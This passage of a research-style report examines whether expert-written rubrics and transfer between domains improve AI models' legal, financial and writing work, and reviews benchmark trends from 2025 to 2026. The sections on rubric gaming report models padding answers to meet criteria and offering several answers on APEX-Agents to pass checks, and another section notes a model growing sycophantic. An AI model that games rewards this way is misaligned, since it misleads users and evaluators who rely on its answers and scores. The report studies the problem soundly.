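An easier first step would be to compare the public Olmo checkpoints from before and after preference training on MMLU's professional law and accounting questions, which the published averages combine with 55 other subjects. Scoring these two subjects separately would show whether preference training changes how well a model answers such questions, though multiple-choice scores don't measure whether it would write a better memo for a client.

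## Whether expert feedback and transfer between domains close the gap

A developer who wants better legal memos can pay lawyers to write rubrics for a language model to apply, or hope that training on work lay people can judge accurately will improve the memos too. Expert rubrics would narrow the gap by making ratings of the memos more accurate, while transfer would narrow it even if those ratings stayed poor.

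### How expert judgement becomes a reward

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes how Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has experts write rubrics. One expert writes a realistic request and a reference answer, then breaks the task into 10 to 40 criteria. Another expert reviews the work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

Whoever writes a criterion also tests it on the model that will apply it. They mark an answer by hand and check that the model gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the verdict should change and check that it does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writer fixed this by defining alliteration more narrowly.

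Applying a finished rubric costs very little. In *Autorubric* (2026), using a model to judge responses against expert-written criteria cost about $12 for 50 training steps, not counting the experts' time writing the criteria. One pooled comparison by the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* cost about $68. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can also supplement automatic checks, for example by penalising faulty steps in a mathematics solution that happens to reach the right answer.

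### A rubric method step by step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out what has become a standard version of the method:

1. A language model reads a reference answer to each prompt and writes a list of criteria, usually seven or eight. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
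3. A judge model decides which criteria each answer meets, and the answer's reward is the weighted share that it meets.
4. An algorithm called GRPO compares the 16 rewards and makes the better answers more likely.

With $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ as the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. The other five criteria (three important, one optional and one pitfall) cover explanations and details. An answer that recommended the wrong dose but met the other six criteria would score 0.81, while one that met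 only the two essential criteria would score 0.38.

Gunjal and colleagues got the best results by showing the judge the whole list and asking for one overall score. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about 20,000 science prompts. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this method produced relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on the science test GPQA.

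A smaller experiment compared sources of reward on the same pool of HealthBench prompts.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

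A reference answer and a model-written rubric each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from good answers. A developer might therefore need lawyers mainly to supply sound memos, and could have a model list many of the criteria.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the main HealthBench results, so its mistakes could have inflated both. The gain on GPQA is more reliable in this respect because that test has an answer key.

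### Results in law and finance

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained models on Chinese law using criteria that legal experts helped to define. The criteria covered style, legal elements (such as parties, facts and statutes) and the chain of reasoning. Programs and a language model scored answers on each criterion. Answers of different quality often tied, as they did in the lawyers' rubric scores in *JudgmentBench*, so the team used the scores to build pairs of better and worse answers and trained reward models on those pairs.

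The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The team trained it separately for each quality.

| Test | Starting model | Preference training on the pairs | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style (out of 10) | 3.08 | 5.21 | 7.32 | 8.54 |
| Legal elements (out of 100) | 57.78 | 58.13 | 60.62 | 66.66 |
| Chain of reasoning (out of 100) | 53.55 | 54.47 | 55.99 | 56.40 |

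Preference training closed about 31% of the distance to a perfect score on style, but only 1% on legal elements and 2% on reasoning. Reinforcement learning after imitation closed 46% of the remaining distance on style, 15% on legal elements and 1% on reasoning. The tests differ, so these shares are only a rough guide. Style also had the simplest reward, a program that compared each answer's vocabulary and sentence structure with those of real court judgments. Experts had helped design the criteria, but the quality that was easiest to measure still improved most.

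The gain on legal elements is still substantial. Accuracy on financial calculations in legal cases, for example, rose from 81.8% after imitation to 89.8% after reinforcement learning. When the team instead rewarded only final answers that a program could check, the average for legal elements was 60.86, almost the same as after imitation alone. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports a similar advantage for rubrics. A small model's score rose from 4.02 to 4.77 when the reward covered its reasoning, and to 4.31 when it covered only the final answer.

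The evidence from finance is weaker. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their verdicts, and the team turned the explanations into four criteria. Combining these criteria with an automatic measure of search quality improved results by up to about 6% over pass-or-fail rewards. But the test questions were on general knowledge, so the results are little evidence about finance and none about company valuation.

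The Vanguard experiment does help to explain why partial credit matters for difficult work. GRPO gives answer $i$ an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model writes eight valuations, each with a 10% chance of passing. All eight will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). A pass-or-fail reward is useless in those cases, but a rubric could still give a higher score to the valuation with the most sensible growth rate. In the Vanguard experiment, rewards differed between answers in 44% of groups with the combined reward, compared with 6.5% with the pass-or-fail reward.

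*PRBench* (2025) adds a large public set of expert criteria for law and finance, partly for research on reward models. However, none of these studies compared a model trained on lawyers' labels with one trained on lay people's labels for the same memos. They show that expert criteria can improve legal work, but not how much of the improvement depends on expertise.

### When higher rubric scores mean worse answers

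A model can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing what the rubric's writers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models in medicine and science using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used) or a stronger one. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met during training. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

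Even with the stronger judge, the medical answers seemed to get worse overall. The three frontier models chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and it is easier to list what an answer should contain than to anticipate every way it could mislead.

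*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this problem to adding up points across criteria, as in the bicarbonate example, where an answer could recommend the wrong dose and still score 0.81. Training on summed criteria raised a small model's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether answers made the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

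One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only when an answer meets all of them. Suppose a group contains an urgent medical decision, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and a reminder to drink water, which it can always add. If the two are scored separately for half a point each, adding the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.5. If the answer must meet both to earn a full point, adding the reminder raises it by only 0.2. Once the model always includes the reminder, getting the decision right every time adds 0.4 with separate scoring and 0.8 with grouped scoring.

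Grouping the criteria and adding conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so excessive length was not the main cause of the low score.

The damage from summed criteria varied by domain. The table shows the change in appropriateness on 200 prompts per domain, and then how often two model judges, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers.

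| Domain | Change in appropriateness | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Writing improved while medical answers got worse, which is the kind of uneven result the prediction about prose and law suggests. But the study attributes the losses to what the rubrics rewarded and does not explain the improvement in writing. The judges also disagreed almost completely about science, so a model's overall preference is not a reliable standard there.

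Both studies of rubric gaming used model-generated rubrics for training, so their results may overstate the problem for criteria that experts write. Physicians' rubrics may not avoid it, though, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 76% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also rewarded including something. *Autorubric*, which used expert-written criteria, likewise reports the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

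### Training on easy questions to answer hard ones

Lay people may be able to judge answers to simple legal questions even if they can't judge answers to difficult ones. If training on the simple questions improves a model's answers to the difficult ones, developers could rely less on lawyers for feedback.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this kind of transfer with questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no such training. Their measure was the share of the benefit that easy questions recovered:

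$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}$$

If a model scored 50% without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions would have recovered 80% of the gain from training on hard ones. In most tests the share recovered was between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the difference in difficulty was very large. On college science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gain, and training on third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

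The likely explanation is that the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, and a few easy examples prompted them to use it. In some tests, the only training was ten solved examples placed in the prompt. Easy legal examples would likewise help only with law the model already knew.

Easy training examples can be better than hard ones if their labels are more accurate. In one comparison, easy questions with 10% of their labels wrong were at least as useful as hard questions with 20% wrong. A developer might therefore gain more from lay judgements on legal questions whose answers people can look up than from lay judgements on complicated memos. However, mislabelling a fixed share of answers, as this comparison did, doesn't reproduce a bias that raters share, such as a preference for confident answers.

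Hase and colleagues trained their models on easy questions using known correct answers, not raters' preferences, though one of the models had already gone through preference training. A closer test of preference training in law would be to train a model on lay people's choices between answers to simple legal questions, then have lawyers grade its memos on difficult ones.

Even within a subject, training on one kind of answer may not improve another. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on summed rubric rewards raised the small model's HealthBench score by 5.8 points but lowered its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, by 2.6. Comparable training in science, however, raised its GPQA score by 3.6 points.

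### Transfer from one subject to another

Easy-to-hard transfer within law would reduce the need for expert raters, but it wouldn't show that training a model to write better essays also improves its legal memos. The fourth premise is about transfer between subjects, which depends on whether the subjects require the same skills.

Some habits seem to transfer widely. Surge AI trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 requests, mostly for business writing and planning, each with expert criteria. The share of criteria it met on unseen requests rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. It also improved by 8.4 points on an independently written test of instruction following and by 10.1 points on a test of longer conversations, although its training contained only single requests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* suggests that both require keeping track of many instructions at once. Writing a legal memo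 also requires this.

In another experiment, a larger model was trained on tasks in a simulated company, mainly customer support, with rewards based on expert rubrics. Its success rate on those tasks rose by 11.4 points. On a test of very different work, such as managing computer systems and grading coursework, it rose by 6.8 points, from 18.8% to 25.6%. The model had improved at breaking tasks into steps and applying policies correctly. These results come from a company that sells expert data, and the experiment with the smaller model was a single training run.

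A model that learns to organise prose clearly and follow instructions could therefore do the same in legal work, but it is less likely to learn from prose which precedent controls a case. The fourth premise would then hold for legal judgement but not for style.

Harmful habits can transfer as well. Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after training on pairs that nobody had chosen for agreeableness. If lay raters teach a model to sound confident in casual conversation, it may also sound confident in a valuation that needs several caveats, which would make its expert work less reliable.

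### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might suggest that abilities improve together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly 17 benchmarks rank models, grouping the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

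Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. Several older Claude models scored highest on the second component, which accounted for less of the variation. These models were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

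Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for the work on each ability.

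The second component slightly supports the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become equally strong at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data for particular industries stronger evidence. This is not decisive either, because training on data from one industry might also improve work in others.

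High correlations don't mean that abilities improve at the same rate. Consider four invented models, in order of release.

| Model | Prose score | Law score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 55 | 12 |
| C | 70 | 14 |
| D | 85 | 16 |

Both tests rank the models identically, so the rank correlation is 1. Each new model scores 15 points higher than the last in prose and 2 points higher in law, so a single component would also account for all the variation, even though prose improves 7.5 times as fast.

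The wide spread of release dates also raises the correlations. Epoch AI notes that one benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models released so far apart in the same order. Comparing models released within a few months of one another would give better evidence about whether models that are good at one subject tend to be good at another.

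These data also provide little evidence about prose, law or valuation, none of which had its own category. Most of the benchmarks with large weights in the first component, such as GPQA and tests of coding and mathematics, have answers that a key or a program can check. These benchmarks could share a strong common factor that is much more weakly related to performance on work that a lay reader or a lawyer has to judge.

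Even in a deep world, preference training on prose would improve legal work only if it raised the underlying ability rather than just changing the model's style. In a contingent world, a developer could still make legal work keep pace by paying for enough legal expertise. Ease of evaluation would then affect progress mainly through the cost of expert judgements.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that weren't part of their training and checking whether the scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks qualify.

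## Benchmark trends in lay-judged, expert-judged and machine-checked work

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, language models seem to have improved faster at legal and financial work than at writing that lay people can judge. Scores rose steeply in mathematics and in professional work that experts judge, while visitors to a large public arena only slightly preferred the newest models' creative writing to that of a model about a year older. If preference training had driven most of the recent progress, the writing should have improved faster. But models' prose was already well ahead before mid-2025, and the tests use scales that are hard to compare.

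### Mathematics that a program can mark

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with final answers that a program can check. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 27.1% for GPT-5.4 and 35.4% for GPT-5.5. By September, the best score was 97.6%, from GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

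The September figure is for a revised version of the test, so part of the rise could come from the revision. Most of the published percentages fit 48 problems in April and 41 in September. GPT-5.5's 35.4% would then be 17 of 48. If the revision only removed seven problems, and GPT-5.5 had failed all of them, its score would have risen to 41.5%. Corrected answer keys could have added more, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of a 62-point rise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had already scored 83.0% on the revised version.

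Other machine-checked work improved quickly too, though at different rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compares domains by how long their tasks take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon $h$ as the length of task that it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$ is roughly

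$$P = \sigma\big(b\,\log_2(h/t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula and $b$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $b$ at 0.6, its average in METR's original software tests, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

In mathematics contests, science questions and software, the best models had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software doubled its horizon only about every 20 months, which is growth of about half in a year, compared with eightfold for a horizon that doubles every four months.

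Ease of checking doesn't explain these differences well. The computer-use tests are also easy to score, and a passenger can often see at once that a car has made a mistake. One suggested reason for the short computer-use horizons is inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of the failures examined for one test.

METR also warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes performance on them easy to improve through reinforcement learning. Researchers may build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress soon. The comparison includes no legal memos, valuations or short stories, so it can show that machine-checked skills improved quickly, but not that they improved faster than other skills.

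### Professional work compared blind

*GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, which OpenAI chose because they account for a large share of wages in the biggest sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compare unlabelled results from models and a professional, and decide which is better or call a tie.

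In the original 2025 study, experts judged the top model, Claude Opus 4.1, to have done work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the top score in February 2026 at 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. By April, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI. All three figures count ties as successes.

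Progress then seems to slow, since GPT-5.4 had already scored 83.0%, but the scores may be close to the highest that this kind of grading allows. If experts pick the better work about 82% of the time, as estimated, a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons. This limit is approximate, because ties add to the score and experts are probably more accurate when one result is much better. Even so, a small gain near this level is weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

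The series also has a gap after April. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own adaptation of the test, rated Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to winning about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra's lower rating may reflect less work on each task rather than less ability. These ratings don't continue the expert series because the judge was a language model.

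### How much appearance counts with experts

The experts in *GDPval* rewarded presentation as well as substance. GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on plain text and was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and scored higher overall. The occupations behind the plain-text tasks differ from those behind the slides, so file format may not fully explain why each model did better on different tasks.

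An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence. Before the experiment, more than half of the model's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. OpenAI wrote a long prompt instructing the model to turn each page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also told the model to check its work against the task's instructions, but most of it concerned layout.

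The experts had reason to reward good layout, because it is part of a professional's job and a client may reasonably reject a report that is hard to read. But if a model wins more often because its slides are tidier, that doesn't show it has become better at law or finance. Brand and Burnham add that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company got its experts to judge as a paying customer would instead of by superficial features.

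A win rate gives a dangerous error the same weight as a slightly weaker report, but expert reviews of GPT-5's losses give some idea of how serious the substantive errors were. When other experts reviewed the losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of their ratings, they rated the work bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% catastrophic.

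### Banking, consulting and law

Appearance should matter less in the *APEX-Agents* test (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). To build it, Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data, had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out projects for five to ten days. The resulting emails, spreadsheets and documents became 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each. A model has to find what it needs in those files and complete a task that would take a professional one or two hours.

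Experts wrote an average of about four criteria per task, such as the correct value of a company's price-to-earnings ratio. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then graded the responses against these criteria, so the experts influenced the score by writing the criteria rather than by grading each response. Gemini's verdicts matched human labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria. For 422 of the 480 tasks, the model being tested only has to reply with a message, which leaves little room for attractive formatting.

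In January 2026, the best models met every criterion on 27.3% of banking tasks, 25.9% of law tasks and 22.7% of consulting tasks. The best overall score was 24.0%. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.6 raised it to 30% in February, on the same tasks and by the same measure.

Later figures are not comparable with this series because they give partial credit. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a leaderboard that includes GPT-6 Astra, ranks models by the average share of criteria met. Its best scores are 67.9% in law, 67.3% in consulting and 55.7% in banking. The best average in January was 39.5%, so on the same measure the top score rose from about 40%, rather than 24%, to somewhere in the low sixties.

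The change of measure could also explain why banking fell from first place to last. Requiring a model to meet every criterion favours tasks with fewer criteria, and partial credit removes that advantage. Banking tasks have about three criteria on average, and law tasks have between four and five. If a model met each criterion 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 34% of tasks with three criteria but only 17% of tasks with five. It would meet 70% of the criteria on average in both cases.

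Some of the higher scores also came from rubric gaming. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, report that models had begun to give several answers to tasks that called for one. The criteria checked only whether the right answer was present, so a model could pass by valuing a company using both the mean and the median, when a banker would have had to choose one. Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that did this. It then clarified the tasks, kept 80 in each profession and trained a new judge to give no credit for multiple answers.

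Claude Fable 5.1 leads the revised test, meeting every criterion on 68.6% of tasks. The measure is the same as in January, but clearer tasks raised scores generally, so the increase from January's 24.0% overstates the improvement. Some older models would have scored over 20% higher if the judge had accepted multiple answers.

Much of the improvement may have come from reliability and working habits. In January, GPT-5.2 completed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 23.0% on an average attempt and 11.0% on all eight. Bennett and colleagues found that models often did much better on the revised test when they searched the simulated office's messages for the conventions its staff followed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15% of attempts. A developer could teach a model to search the messages without teaching it any law or finance.

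### Work that is easy to see but hard to do

The Remote Labor Index, a third test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, conflicts with the idea that easily judged work improves first. Its tasks are projects that freelancers had completed for clients, such as animations of a pair of earbuds or views of a redesigned flat. Its makers selected projects whose results people can judge mainly by looking. A lay person could spot many of the flaws in such work more easily than an error in a legal memo.

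In February 2026, the best model nonetheless matched or beat the freelancer's work on only 4% of projects. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average. Current models are weaker with images and video than with text, and the tested models lacked some of the software a designer would use. The ease of judging the work evidently didn't make up for these obstacles.

### Creative writing in a public arena

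Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, choose their own prompts and vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. Nobody requires them to have training in writing, so the site's creative-writing category is the closest thing to a long-running measure of lay taste. Its ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A model that leads another by $D$ points should win a share $w$ of their comparisons:

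$$w = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

The highest rating in early March 2026 was 1,487 ± 18 (Arena, 2026). On 22 November, the highest was 1,525, held by Claude Fable 5.2. If the scale stayed fixed, visitors would choose November's leader over March's about 55% of the time.

The scale may have shifted, because these ratings depend on which other models are in the comparison. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains that a model's rating can change even if its stories don't, which is why Epoch AI stopped updating its record of one story-writing benchmark when that benchmark adopted such ratings. Comparing old and new models on the same day avoids the problem. In Arena's November list, Gemini 3 Pro, then about a year old, has a rating of 1,484. Visitors would prefer Fable 5.2 to it about 56% of the time.

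Progress before the past year was much larger. The lowest-rated models in March, mostly from 2023, were 555 points below the best, which implies that visitors would choose the best about 96% of the time. Lay raters can therefore see a large improvement in writing.

Results on professional work and lay-judged writing can diverge, as they do for OpenAI's models. The table compares these models' GDPval results with their creative writing ranks in the November list of 425 models.

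| Model | Released | GDPval | Place for creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | 92nd to 216th, depending on the version |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Not reported | 71st |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% | 204th |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | 149th |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% | 163rd |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% | 145th |

The last GDPval figure includes ties, and the earlier ones may not, so the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 could be smaller than it looks. Even so, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were far better at professional work than GPT-4o, but arena visitors preferred the creative writing of GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

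OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem in January 2026 when replying to complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was unwieldy and hard to read. He said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He promised better writing in later versions. None of OpenAI's models was in the top 15 for creative writing in November.

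Arena ratings have weaknesses as a measure of writing. A developer can test several versions privately and release the one that visitors like best, which inflates its rating. Quick votes may also reward the wrong qualities. Surge AI believes casual voters favour confident prose and polished formatting over coherence and restraint, so its *Hemingway-bench* has professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing. The company gives the example of a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair that was never there.

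The professional writers also ranked a Claude model, Fable 5, first, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits if developers distrust free public votes, but its criticism is consistent with the differences between lay and trained readers in the study of imitated authors. A single ranking can't show whether professional writers saw faster or slower progress than arena visitors did.

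### Trying a common yardstick

A rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath cannot be compared directly with a rise of 38 points in an arena, because the units differ and only the percentage has a maximum. A percentage also depends on how hard the test's makers made the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 88.5% on OpenAI's internal investment-banking tasks in April 2026. The best banking score on Mercor's later leaderboard was 55.7%, which does not mean that models had become worse at banking.

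One possible measure of progress on work that people compare in pairs is how often judges would choose a new model's work over an older model's. The Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate for GDPval, using professionals as the common opponent. Claude Opus 4.1 had odds of 0.91 to 1 against the professionals (47.6/52.4), and GPT-5.5 had odds of 5.6 to 1 (84.9/15.1). The ratio of these odds is 6.2 to 1, so experts would prefer GPT-5.5's work to Claude Opus 4.1's about 86% of the time. These models came out less than nine months apart, while in creative writing the corresponding figure for a gap of about a year was 56%.

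The comparison is rough, because it counts ties as wins and because arena visitors may agree with one another less. The general readers who compared literary excerpts agreed only about 54% of the time. If arena visitors agreed equally rarely and their disagreements were random errors, a 56% preference could reflect a model whose writing was better on about 71% of prompts. That would narrow the gap between writing and professional work but not close it.

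Win rates against human professionals give a different picture because they show where each kind of work started. When the excerpts came from GPT-4o and two other models of its generation, general readers chose them over those of trained writers about 57% of the time, and trained readers did so 27% of the time. In GDPval, GPT-4o beat professionals only 12.5% of the time. The excerpts were at most 450 words long and the GDPval tasks took hours, so length and difficulty account for some of this gap. Still, prose was well ahead of the GDPval work in models that preceded the recent surge in reasoning, as the prediction suggests.

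Prose may therefore have improved less since then partly because readers saw less room for improvement. Preference training could have worked well earlier even though recent progress in writing has been slow.

Machine-checked work has no human opponent in these tests, so a different comparison is necessary. One option is to measure how the odds of success on each test changed between two successive models from the same company. This controls for release dates and company, but not for changes in the company's training between the two models.

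| Models | Test | What decides the score | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | An answer key | 27.1% → 35.4% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Unit tests | 57.7% → 58.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | GDPval | Experts | 83.0% → 84.9% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | An answer key | 83.0% → 97.6% | 8.3 |
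| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond (science) | An answer key | 94.6% → 96.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | HealthBench Professional | A model grader | 60.5% → 63.4% | 1.1 |

Mathematics improved most both times, but the other machine-checked tests did not reliably improve more than the rest. The software score hardly changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while GDPval improved slightly. Errors in a test's answer key can limit scores near the top, and the HealthBench figure averages partial credit, so its odds are only loosely comparable with the others. OpenAI also chose which results to publish. The table better supports a claim about advanced mathematics than a general rule that machine-checked work improves fastest.

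### What could have caused the pattern

Verifiable-reward training is the most natural explanation for the rise in mathematics. With an answer key, a developer can score answers to every problem it has, without the bias that human raters share. This training explains the gains in professional work less directly, because no program can decide whether a whole consulting report is good.

Training on checkable tasks could still have improved results on GDPval and APEX-Agents through transfer, because many of their tasks involve calculations, long instructions and work with files, all of which developers can train models to do using automatic checks. But ease of checking does not seem to have decided the pace of progress. Banking had the lowest scores of the three professions on the later APEX-Agents leaderboard, even though its tasks often ask for a single number, which is easy to check. Those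 tasks can still be hard because a model may have to update dozens of intermediate values to reach that number.

Spending on expert data is a second explanation. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Mercor offers developers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 domains, from the same network of experts that built APEX-Agents. These tasks have much the same form as the test, so training on them could raise scores in law and banking quickly even though lay people can't judge the work. Some of the rise might not carry over to tasks of a different kind.

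Demand probably directs much of that spending. Businesses pay for spreadsheets, contracts and code, and OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations by how much people earn in them. The tests and the training therefore concentrate on the same valuable work. Short stories attract less money, so a developer has less reason to hire novelists as raters or delay a release to improve its fiction. Altman's explanation of GPT-5.2's prose fits this account, because he described a choice about where to put limited effort and did not mention any difficulty in judging writing.

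Differences between companies also suggest that developers' priorities matter. Claude and Gemini models took 14 of the top 15 places for creative writing in November, and a Meta model took the other. OpenAI's models had none of these places but did well on mathematics and professional work during the same year. Prose is equally easy to judge for every developer, so ease of evaluation can't explain why OpenAI fell behind in writing while others did not. Different priorities can explain the gap, although the companies may also differ in their pretraining data or in how they use lay ratings.

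The two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 models allow a smaller comparison within one developer. The Instruct model ranked 255th for creative writing, and the Think model, which reasons at length, ranked 306th. Both started from the same base model but differed in their imitation data, preference data and verifiable-reward training. The gap suggests that training after the base model affects creative writing, but it does not show which stage was responsible.

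Preference training could still explain part of these trends. Arena ratings rose most while preference training was the main focus of model development, and models wrote prose that pleased general readers long before they could match professionals at legal or financial tasks. But the mix of text in pretraining could explain the order in which these abilities appeared equally well, and imitation training also improved over those years.

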